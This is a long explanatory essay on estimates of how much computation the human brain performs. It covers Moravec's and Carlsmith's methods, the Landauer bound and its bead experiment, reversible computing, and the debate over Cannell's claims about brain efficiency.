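Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made an estimate in 1988 by scaling up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec assumed each fibre signals edges or motion in its own patch of the scene ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, so the whole retina would need 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9 calculations per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and got 10^14 calculations per second for the brain.

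Scaling from the retina to the brain by weight is debatable. Moravec defended it by arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, while Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons because the two tissues differ in structure. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses. Depending on whether it is scaled by weight, neurons, or synapses, Moravec's retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain.

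The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to huge changes in brightness. Later researchers trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina's output neurons, the ganglion cells, send to the brain. A network built by Batty and colleagues (2017) captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells, and Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 for a whole retina. A network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) fitted to salamander cells would need 10^13 for a whole retina. Scaled up to the brain, these figures become 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times what Moravec's retina figure gives.

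Much of that increase may come from how the researchers built their networks. The salamander network uses about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, and a typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells, or roughly 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell. But the cells share most of the computation, so extending the network to 2,500 cells would barely raise the total and would cut the per-cell figure to about 10^7 FLOP/s. Because the per-cell estimate can change 200-fold with the number of cells in the experiment, it is weak evidence about the retina and even weaker evidence about the brain.

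Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It takes 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Getting from there to the brain requires two guesses:

- How much larger would the network have to be to match people fully, including on unusual or altered pictures? The middle guess is 100 times, which raises the cost to 10^12 FLOP/s.
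- How much of the visual cortex's capacity goes on this kind of work? The middle guess is 1%. With 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons in the visual cortex, that is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain.

Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses stretch the range from 10^13 to 3×10^17.

Carlsmith describes the guesses as "very made-up", and the question about the cortex's capacity may not have an answer. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. But an estimate far above 10^17 would require assuming that the network must grow more than a thousandfold to do the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex. That is some reason to think the mechanistic range is not much too low.

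### Estimates from energy and communication

Merkle estimated the brain's computing rate from its 10 watts of usable power, without having to count spikes, and got 2×10^15 operations per second. Merkle used the number of synapses along a given length of fibre to convert the distance that signals travel into synaptic operations. Merkle also multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second, which gave 10^16 operations per second, and scaled up from the retina, which gave 10^12 to 10^14.

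Starting from energy is attractive because researchers know the brain's power use far better than its firing rate. But 10 watts is probably too much for travelling spikes. Howarth and colleagues attributed 16% of the rat cortex's energy use to spikes, and the same share of a 20-watt brain would be about 3 watts. That would lower Merkle's figure to around 6×10^14 operations per second, a small change by the standards of this subject.

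A computer's performance also depends on how fast it can move information. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared brains and computers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. This benchmark measures how many links a computer can follow each second as it searches a large network. In the brain, neurons are the points, synapses are the links, and each spike crossing a synapse counts as one link followed. Grace multiplied 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS.

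This TEPS estimate measures the same quantity as synaptic events per second, so it adds information only when converted to FLOP/s. AI Impacts, which published the estimate, found that eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, the brain would correspond to 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

The conversion assumes that evolution balanced communication against computation the way supercomputer designers do, which is doubtful. A similar comparison with a single chip, the V100, points to a lower number. Paul Christiano, another adviser on Carlsmith's project, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves more than that both within the chip and to other chips, which suggests that the brain may not exceed the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s either. The two comparisons differ by a factor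 of at least 100, so neither is strong evidence.

### From FLOP/s to FLOP per joule

Most of these methods give numbers between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, though several use the same synapse counts and firing rates. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He bases the 10^21 figure partly on the limit method, which starts from the brain's energy supply and the Landauer bound. Both probabilities are his personal judgments, and his training is in philosophy. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward lower numbers than their field as a whole.

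A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could still fall well short of matching the brain, because the estimate assumes it has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Ten V100s would supply the arithmetic, but if each synapse's strength takes one byte to store, the brain's synapses would fill the memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them. Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

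Under those conditions, dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 20 watts gives 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, a tenth of the figure from Sharma's count. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 5×10^11 to 5×10^15 FLOP per joule. These are estimates of how efficient a computer would have to be to do the brain's work on the brain's power, not measurements of the brain itself. If the work takes fewer FLOPs than Carlsmith allows, a less efficient computer could do it on the same power.

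## What the Landauer bound says about the brain

The estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s depend on guesses about which parts of the brain matter and how much arithmetic it takes to model them. A physical limit on the brain does not depend on these guesses. Erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase only so many bits per second. In his limit method, Carlsmith tries to turn this limit into a cap on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain.

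### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer set out the argument in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* in 1961. He imagined a particle that can rest in either of two dips with a hump between them. The left dip stands for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the right dip, whichever dip it started in.

Someone who knows that the particle is in the left-hand dip can push it over the hump and recover the energy as it rolls down into the right-hand one. If it is already on the right, they can leave it alone. Neither case uses any energy overall. But a computer normally has to apply the same routine in both cases, and without friction no single routine can leave the particle at rest on the right from either starting position. The laws of mechanics also work backward in time, so the reversed routine would have to move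 a particle at rest in the right-hand dip sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, which is impossible because the same starting state always leads to the same result. With friction, a particle pushed steadily to the right will settle there from either side, but the friction produces heat.

The least possible heat follows from entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. If the states are equally likely, entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of states.

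1. Before the erasure, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Afterwards it is certainly 1, so its entropy is zero. The computer's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, by the second law of thermodynamics. The entropy of the environment must therefore rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Temperature is the energy it takes to add one unit of entropy to the environment. At temperature T, adding k ln 2 takes at least kT ln 2, which enters the environment as heat.

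In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, describes the bound as little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature. A computer can store some entropy in parts that carry no information, but those parts eventually fill up, so a machine or a brain that keeps running has to pass its entropy to its surroundings.

Landauer's formula covers the simple case of two equally likely states. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute gives the general rule that the minimum energy is kT times the drop in entropy. For example, a bit that is 1 nine times out of ten holds 0.47 bits of information, and resetting it takes less than half as much energy. Strictly speaking, the bound limits how much information a brain can destroy, so a brain could reset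 a predictable switch with less energy than an unpredictable one.

### A test with a glass bead

Nobody tested the bound directly for half a century. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) built a one-bit memory from a glass bead two micrometres wide. They held the bead in water with a laser that switched rapidly between two spots, giving it two resting places with a barrier between them. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, moved the water to drag the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. They used the force on the bead and its recorded movements to calculate the heat released.

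Water molecules knock the bead about, so the heat varied from run to run and was sometimes below the bound. The researchers averaged over more than 600 cycles. The average heat fell as they slowed the erasure, and it levelled off at the Landauer bound when a cycle lasted tens of seconds.

Their erasures succeeded at most about 95% of the time. An erasure that sometimes fails destroys less information, so it can release less heat. For a success rate r, the minimum is:

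kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]

This gives 0.37 kT at a 90% success rate, compared with 0.69 kT for perfect erasure. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) therefore describes the earlier experiment as a test of partial erasure.

### How many erasures 20 watts allows

Erasing one bit at body temperature, about 310 kelvin, releases at least 2.97×10^-21 joules, which is the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 (0.693). At 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most 6.7×10^21 bits per second. Cold weather would not raise this limit, because the brain's heat has to leave through the blood and skull, whose temperature Riedel considers the relevant one.

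The calculation uses only power and temperature, so it gives roughly the same number for a 20-watt light bulb, even though the bulb does no computing. The result is only an upper limit on how much the brain could compute. Riedel expects the actual amount to be much lower, partly because most of the brain's heat comes from cell maintenance and other processes unrelated to computing.

If the brain's operations were like a computer's, the cap on erasures would also cap its FLOP/s. Carlsmith shows that the FLOP/s cap depends on the number of bits each operation erases. The last row of the table extends his calculation to the number of transistors in a real multiplier.

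| Type of operation | Bits erased per operation | Maximum operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Any operation that erases one bit | 1 | 7×10^21 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, counting only the lost inputs | 8 | 10^21 |
| 8-bit multiplication, efficient current design | 512 | 10^19 |
| 8-bit multiplication, one erasure per transistor | about 3,000 | 2×10^18 |

An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits unless the computer keeps a copy of the inputs. Multiplier circuits also discard their intermediate results. Hänninen and colleagues (2011) estimated that the most efficient of the current designs they compared erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, which is 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. Actual chips erase about one bit whenever a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors.

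Carlsmith gives little weight to the 10^19 figure because an analog circuit, which represents numbers by the size of a current, can multiply with only four to eight transistors. The brain might have similar shortcuts. Even the 10^21 figure depends on the assumption that the brain discards its inputs the way ordinary digital arithmetic does.

### From erasures to FLOP/s

Even if the brain erases at most N bits per second, a computer might need more than N FLOP/s to match it. The philosopher David Wallace suggested factoring to Carlsmith as an example. A program that takes in 15 and returns its prime factors, 3 and 5, need not erase any information, because multiplying the factors gives 15 again. The same is true of the product of two enormous primes, but finding those factors could take a huge number of FLOPs. If the brain had mechanisms that did this sort of work without erasing their intermediate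 results, replacing those mechanisms would take far more FLOPs than the number of bits they erased.

Paul Christiano gives a more brain-like example in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020). Much of the computation in artificial neural networks consists of multiplying lists of numbers by grids of numbers called matrices. Christiano imagines proteins that perform large matrix multiplications directly. To avoid erasing information, they would have to use matrices whose effects can be undone, but he says these are just as useful for deep learning. The Landauer bound therefore cannot rule out such proteins, however implausible they are for other reasons.

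Carlsmith needs two more premises to get from erasures to FLOP/s: that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that operation. One set of arguments for these premises concerns algorithms. Riedel points out that the software people write erases a lot of information. So does perception, because someone dodging a rock has to reduce trillions of photons to a choice between left and right. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, adds in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) that computers generally erase about one bit per operation, rather than doing a long series of complicated things with one bit before erasing it.

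These arguments suggest that erasure is normal, but they don't show that the brain has to erase bits. Riedel cites factoring as evidence for the premise, since ordinary factoring takes vastly more steps than the number has digits, and those steps erase bits. Whether factoring supports or undermines the premise depends on whether the brain has hardware that can avoid erasing bits. Christiano notes that if evolution had access to such hardware, brains may have relied on it from the start.

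The hardware arguments seem stronger. The brain could do more than one FLOP's worth of useful work per kT ln 2 of energy only if its parts wasted almost no energy. The V100 chip uses about a billion times kT ln 2 per FLOP. Neurons look wasteful too, since a single spike in the cortex releases tens of billions of kT. Kaplan says the brain has to boost its signals above the noise, which produces heat, and that it relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. Avoiding these losses would take a specialised component inside each neuron, in an environment carefully arranged for it.

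Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith puts the brain's supply at no more than about 2×10^20 ATP per second, so on that assumption 2×10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

As Carlsmith recognises, the hardware arguments barely use Landauer's principle. They go directly from the brain's heat output to the FLOPs needed, and the energy from one ATP molecule would serve that purpose as well as kT ln 2. The limit method therefore rests mostly on a judgment about biology, and the bound mainly supplies a convenient unit.

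### What the physicists made of it

Carlsmith discussed the method with several experts in physics and computing. Riedel, Kaplan, Wolpert and Michael Frank all accepted the cap on erasures, at least as a rough estimate, but differed on how much it shows.

Riedel was very convinced of the cap itself. He also thought it reasonable to infer a cap on FLOP/s, provided a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, and he would be fairly shocked if it couldn't.

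Kaplan thought the cap was sound but so loose that it hardly seemed relevant. He compared it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. But he thought it was a useful reply to people who say that nobody has any idea how much computation the brain does, or that matching it would require a very detailed biophysical simulation. Markram's estimate for simulating the brain's molecules is about 60 million times the highest cap. The 2×10^21 FLOP/s implied by Beniaguev and colleagues' networks is below the highest cap but about twice the 8-bit one.

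Wolpert accepted the calculation only as a first pass. Landauer's principle applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a computation, but the brain constantly takes in new information while its overall entropy stays about the same. Distant bits in the brain are also correlated, and the brain exchanges heat with several parts of its surroundings. Wolpert thought a rigorous version would be a large research project, but he also thought that anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s should have an answer to the simple calculation.

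Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, was the most cautious about drawing conclusions about FLOP/s. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he suggested that some slow chemical reactions in cells might do useful work for less than kT per operation. He knew of no evidence that such reactions matter to thinking, and none that rules it out. He leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model could leave them out, but said he wasn't an expert on neural computation.

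Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, and that even 10^20 is probably more than enough. He relied heavily on the experts' confidence and on the lower estimates from other methods, so the limit method is only partly independent evidence. It is most useful for ruling out extremely high estimates, and it can't help decide between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s because both are far below the limit.

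### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing means computing in steps that can each be undone, so that no information disappears. The operation AND, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so an ordinary AND gate loses information. A machine that keeps both inputs alongside the result loses no information.

Landauer considered a device of this kind in 1961 but didn't think it could lead to a useful computer. Over a long program, the machine would fill up with intermediate results. It would also need a supply of blank bits, and preparing them would require the erasures the machine was supposed to avoid.

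Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way around this. The input and the program determine the stored history, so the machine can copy out its answer and then run the computation backward, which returns its working memory to a blank state without erasing anything. According to Riedel, a later version of Bennett's method makes large computations at most two or three times slower, with a modest increase in memory.

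Landauer came to accept that computation has no unavoidable energy requirement per step, as he wrote in *Information Is Physical*. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he wrote that only discarding information carries an unavoidable penalty, and that in this field "All of the first answers have been misleading." *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that gives this view some support. Researchers moved electric charge across a resistor without erasing known information and lost much less than kT ln 2 of energy.

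The bound therefore limits only computation that erases information. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the retina takes in 36 gigabits per second. Erasing all of that at body temperature would take at least about 10^-10 watts. In principle, an ideal reversible machine could do any amount of processing on this input with no more power than that, except what it needs to erase its answers.

Wolpert argues that reversible computing does not escape the bound in practice. Reusing the machine requires erasing the old input and all intermediate results, which he says cancels the energy saved. Riedel agrees that inputs and outputs must be erased, but replies that the intermediate results of most interesting computations take up far more memory. Bennett's method clears those results by running the computation backward, so Riedel's reply seems right for long computations on small inputs. Wolpert's objection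 is stronger for tasks that take in a lot of data and do little with it.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* shows that the answer also depends on which steps the energy total includes. A machine with a supply of blank memory can copy any number of bits into it while releasing almost no heat, but making that memory blank took energy. The Landauer bound applies again once the total covers a full cycle in which the machine reuses its memory, as a brain must do for decades.

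The difference between erasing and computing also matters when estimating the minimum power that intelligence requires. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, derives a minimum by assuming that a system's intelligence is at most proportional to its number of irreversible operations, because, he argues, planning involves merging possible histories and overwriting memories. Reversible computing casts doubt on this assumption, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies. The formula also contains an unknown constant, the amount of intelligence per irreversible operation, so it doesn't give a number of watts for a human-level mind.

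Reversible computers are hard to build. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that practical limitations still make them use significant energy. An ordinary computer can use energy to force its parts back into a known state, but a reversible one has to work with whatever state they end up in. Frank said in 2020 that the closest things to a reversible computer were simple devices such as oscillators, and that the transition to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers solved the basic problems. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. He thought the biggest challenge was making reversible devices fast without wasting energy.

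### What speed and reliability add

Ordinary erasure, too, releases more heat when it is done faster. The kT ln 2 minimum applies only to an infinitely slow process, and *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) notes that any erasure completed in a finite time releases more. In the experiment by Bérut and colleagues, the extra heat in long cycles was inversely proportional to cycle length, so halving the length doubled the extra heat.

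Landauer's original work used the physics of systems in or near equilibrium, but working computers operate far from it. Stochastic thermodynamics, a newer field, covers small systems that are driven far from equilibrium and subject to random fluctuations. It divides the energy used in a computation into the Landauer minimum, which is recoverable in principle, and an additional irrecoverable loss whose size depends on the device. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) examines a memory with little friction, and *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (2026) examines an operator with limited control over the device.

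Bérut's bead took about a second to settle, so erasing it with little energy had to be slow. A smaller memory might settle much faster and need less energy above the Landauer bound to be erased at the same speed. To work out this extra energy for the brain, researchers would need to know what physically holds its bits, and Wolpert says that they are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes. Any extra energy per erasure reduces the number of erasures that 20 watts can power, so the cap of 6.7×10^21 remains valid, but the real limit must be lower.

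It is less clear that reliability adds to the minimum energy. A memory needs an energy barrier high enough to stop random motion from flipping the bit. With a barrier of 8 kT, Bérut's bead would jump across about once every 3,000 seconds. The waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so at 20 kT it would be about 15 years.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that a reliable erasure takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the minimum for an unreliable one. This would lower the cap to about 1.3×10^20 erasures per second. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that Cannell took the formula from a passage where Frank made a temporary assumption about how the energy is used.

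The physics of the bead experiment supports the objection. Bérut and colleagues reasoned that raising and lowering the barrier slowly adds no heat overall, so a high barrier can protect a bit without increasing the heat released when it is erased. The minimum heat in their formula also rises only to kT ln 2 as the success rate approaches 100%. The second law therefore does not require Cannell's factor of 50. The factor could still be realistic for fast, reliable hardware, because a device that has to switch quickly may be unable to recover the energy it puts into the barrier.

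## How close the brain comes to the physical limit

On 20 watts, the brain can erase at most 6.7×10^21 bits per second. How close it comes to that limit depends on how many bits it erases, which nobody has measured. Published estimates of the ratio between the energy it uses and the minimum it needs range from barely more than 1 to about 10^11, mostly because they count different things.

### From one bit per spike to a million per synapse

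The simplest assumption is that each operation erases one bit. The brain's energy use is then 7×10^8 times the Landauer bound at the low end of Carlsmith's range (10^13 operations per second), 7×10^6 times at 10^15, and 7×10^4 times at the high end (10^17). But as a commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out, Carlsmith's range covers the compute needed to model the brain, not how much computation the brain performs.

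Sandberg tried to count the lost information directly. Suppose an observer knows the state of a network of neurons to a certain precision. If the network is chaotic, small differences grow, so the range of states it might be in keeps expanding. Each time that range doubles, the observer loses one bit. Monteforte and Wolf (2010) found that networks of a simple model neuron lose roughly one bit per neuron per spike. At that rate, a brain with 10^11 neurons, each firing about once a second, would lose about 10^11 bits per second.

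Sandberg used 1.3×10^-21 joules for the Landauer bound at body temperature, which gives a minimum of 1.3×10^-10 watts. The correct value is 2.97×10^-21 joules. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm gives the lower figure. The correction raises the minimum to 3×10^-10 watts, so the brain uses about 7×10^10 times the minimum, still close to 11 orders of magnitude more. Sandberg calls this minimum a very weak bound. It is also indirect, because the method measures how fast similar states diverge, while the Landauer bound applies when different states merge into one.

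Another calculation in the same paper points almost the opposite way. Sandberg divided the bit erasures that 20 watts allows among 8,000 synapses on each of 10^11 neurons, then compared each synapse's share with the 1.2 million FLOP/s that the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes. With the corrected bound, a synapse could perform about 8.4 million erasures per second, only seven times what the model needs if each FLOP erases one bit. Sandberg concluded that synapses are "fairly computationally efficient". But Izhikevich's model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the arithmetic, which raises the ratio to about 650 without any change in the energy the synapse uses.

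The table divides 20 watts by the least power that each count would require.

| What is counted | Bits erased per second | Brain's power relative to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per spike, at one spike per second (Sandberg) | 10^11 | 7×10^10 |
| One bit per operation, at 10^13 operations per second | 10^13 | 7×10^8 |
| One bit per operation, at 10^15 operations per second | 10^15 | 7×10^6 |
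| One bit per operation, at 10^17 operations per second | 10^17 | 7×10^4 |
| 128 bits per operation, at 6×10^18 operations per second (*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*) | 8×10^20 | 8 |
| One bit per FLOP of a Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse (Sandberg) | 10^21 | 7 |

### Thousands of ions for each signal

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, from late 2021, falls between the 10^15 and 10^17 rows. In the passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, an enzyme that may be close to 100% efficient but is more than 1.5 billion years old and underlies all metabolism. He thinks biology is much less efficient at large, complicated things that it started doing recently, such as pumping all the ions needed for a brain's signals.

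Half a million times the Landauer bound is about 1.5×10^-15 joules, enough to pump about 54,000 sodium ions out of a cell. Lennie estimates that an average synaptic event uses 7×10^-15 joules, which is more than two million times the bound. So if a synaptic event is equivalent to one bit erasure, Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is about right or a little low.

A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* made a similar argument about synapses. About 10,000 transmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and the cell must then recollect them. Thousands of ions pass through the receiving membrane, and pumps have to remove them. Each of these steps is irreversible. The commenter could not see how such a system could be within even three orders of magnitude of the best possible efficiency.

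These numbers show that neurons use a lot of energy per signal. Whether they waste it depends on how many particles a signal needs.

### Cannell's case that the brain needs its ions

Jacob Cannell thinks a synapse needs roughly as many ions as it uses. In *Brain Efficiency*, he compares the brain with the best conventional computer of the same size and speed, meaning one that turns the energy of its signals into heat, as all current chips do. He uses three steps to estimate the least power such a machine would need.

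He starts with the energy needed to hold a bit reliably. A bit held with 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer minimum, is wrong almost half the time. With 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1% of the time, and with 1 electronvolt, or 1.6×10^-19 joules, about once in 10^25. A graphics chip with 10^10 transistors running at 10^9 cycles a second performs about 10^25 switching events in two weeks, so it needs roughly the reliability that 1 electronvolt provides.

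To estimate the energy used by wiring, Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which needs 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. That is 10^-14 to 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre, which agrees well with measurements of wires on real chips. His estimate implies that the brain has about 10^9 metres of nerve fibre, carrying an average of 10 bits per second. Moving those bits would take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals could be less reliable.

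The last step is the work of the synapses, each of which scales an incoming signal by its own strength. This is like multiplying two numbers, with the result represented by the amount of charge that crosses the membrane. Because the charge carriers move partly at random, the number of distinguishable levels grows only with the square root of the number of carriers. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes about 256^2, or 65,000, carriers. Cannell's more detailed formula gives about 100,000. At roughly 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, one multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt.

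A conventional machine would need at least 0.2 to 2 watts for its wires and synapses together. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so by these figures the brain uses 5 to 50 times that minimum. He describes the brain as within an order of magnitude or so of the minimum.

The estimate of 100,000 carriers is also within an order of magnitude of the number of ions that cross the receiving membrane at a typical synapse. If Cannell is right about precision, the ions that Yudkowsky considers wasteful are what make the signal precise. Cannell adds that a synapse also stores its own strength and adjusts it as the brain learns. He estimates that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do all this, each using at least 1 electronvolt, or about 10 with its wiring. The total is at least 1.6×10^-14 joules, more than twice what an average synaptic event uses. By this count,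 the brain is more energy-efficient than any conventional digital machine could be.

Cannell limits the claim to a machine of the brain's size, since a smaller one would have shorter wires. He thinks the brain's radius is probably about 10 times larger than it needs to be, and at most 100 times. But he argues that a much smaller brain would overheat. He calculates that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

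That temperature assumes the brain loses its heat by radiation, but blood carries most of it away. A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* considered cooling by conduction instead. Halving the brain's width would halve the length of its wires, and therefore its power, while its surface would shrink to a quarter. Twice as much heat would have to leave through each square centimetre, but it would have half as far to travel, so the temperature would stay the same. Cannell replied that a given flow of coolant can carry away only so much heat. He thought the heat the coolant could remove would fall to a quarter, while the power would at best fall by half. The exchange did not settle how much a brain could shrink, but it does show that the figure of 1,180 kelvin is unreliable.

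### What the laws of physics require

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil answered Cannell in April 2023, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. DaemonicSigil objected to Cannell's first step, arguing that a device can in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit. The physics of the bead experiment supports this objection.

DaemonicSigil also points out that nothing in physics requires a multiplication to be analog. A digital multiplier with two 8-bit inputs needs to erase at most 16 bits, so its minimum energy is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Even if the noise in analog signals were useful to the brain, it would not raise the minimum, because absorbing a random bit from the surroundings yields energy.

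No known multiplier approaches the limit of 0.32 electronvolts, because that limit assumes that the circuit gets rid of its intermediate results without erasing them. The efficient design that Carlsmith considered erases 512 bits per multiplication, which would take at least 9.5 electronvolts. A standard 8-bit multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, and if each used 1 electronvolt, a multiplication would take 3,000 electronvolts, half of Cannell's figure of 6,000. So most of the difference between 0.32 and 6,000 electronvolts comes from assumptions about what engineers can build.

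As for wires, DaemonicSigil argued that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and slowing it down could in principle recover the energy used to set it moving. Cannell had already accepted that light can carry signals with very little loss, but he considered optical parts too bulky for the short connections that make up most of a chip, and superconducting wires too impractical. DaemonicSigil replied that superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. If no one could build a more efficient computer than the brain, that would be because engineering limits are much tighter than thermodynamic ones, and calling the brain close to the thermodynamic limit would be misleading.

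Cannell answered that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, and that a reversible computer could obviously be more efficient than the brain. He accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. But he thought Yudkowsky must have been discussing conventional machines too, because Yudkowsky attributed the brain's inefficiency to the ions that neurons pump along their fibres, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with a computer whose wires lose no energy.

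Cannell has a good argument against applying Yudkowsky's figure to conventional machines. A computer a million times more efficient than a 10-watt brain would run on 10^-5 watts. If it performed 10^15 operations per second, each operation could use only 10^-20 joules, or about three times kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Ordinary 8-bit arithmetic erases at least eight bits per operation, so it would exceed that limit even if each erasure used the minimum energy. A millionfold improvement would require reversible computing or a way to think with far fewer operations.

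Other critics accepted Cannell's physics but doubted that it showed how efficiently the brain thinks. In the discussion of the $250 prize, one commenter suggested that the brain could lose many of its neurons without much change in what it computes, and compared it to a 1980s transistor, which might need all the energy it uses and still be far worse than a newer design. Cannell replied that people rate graphics chips by their operations per second even when the software wastes most of them multiplying by zero. That is a fair way to compare hardware, but it limits his conclusion to the efficiency of synapses and wires. A brain made of efficient parts could still use far more of them than a task requires.

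### The dispute over wires

Cannell's answer to DaemonicSigil doesn't defend his figure for wires against two other critics, who based their objections on ordinary metal wires. The organiser of the prize had been impressed by *Brain Efficiency* and puzzled that so few people discussed it, and in April 2023 offered $250 for a serious review of its technical claims. The offer attracted more than 100 detailed comments.

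Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the idea that a wire consists of nanometre tiles that each hold a separate bit. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes his example of a wire 100 micrometres long, in which the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Electrical signals travel so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. Copying a bit from one tile to the next would release heat because the tiles could start with different values and must end up with the same one. In this wire the tiles never have different values, so there is nothing to erase.

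Another winning entry calculated the energy lost in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. About 0.9 watts of the signal turns into heat. By standard formulas for noise and channel capacity, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 6×10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The loss per bit is also only about a fiftieth of kT ln 2 for each nanometre, so even the most generous version of the tile model fails.

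This cable is much too thick to wire a chip or a brain. The losses Cannell quotes are realistic for wires on chips, but the entry attributes them to a wide range of engineering constraints, so engineers may be able to reduce them. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post cited an analysis from the University of California, Berkeley, of optical links that would use about 10^-15 joules per bit from end to end. Even by Cannell's figures, these links would use less energy than metal wires over any distance above 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell guessed that replacing every wire longer than 100 micrometres with optical links might halve the energy that a chip's wiring uses.

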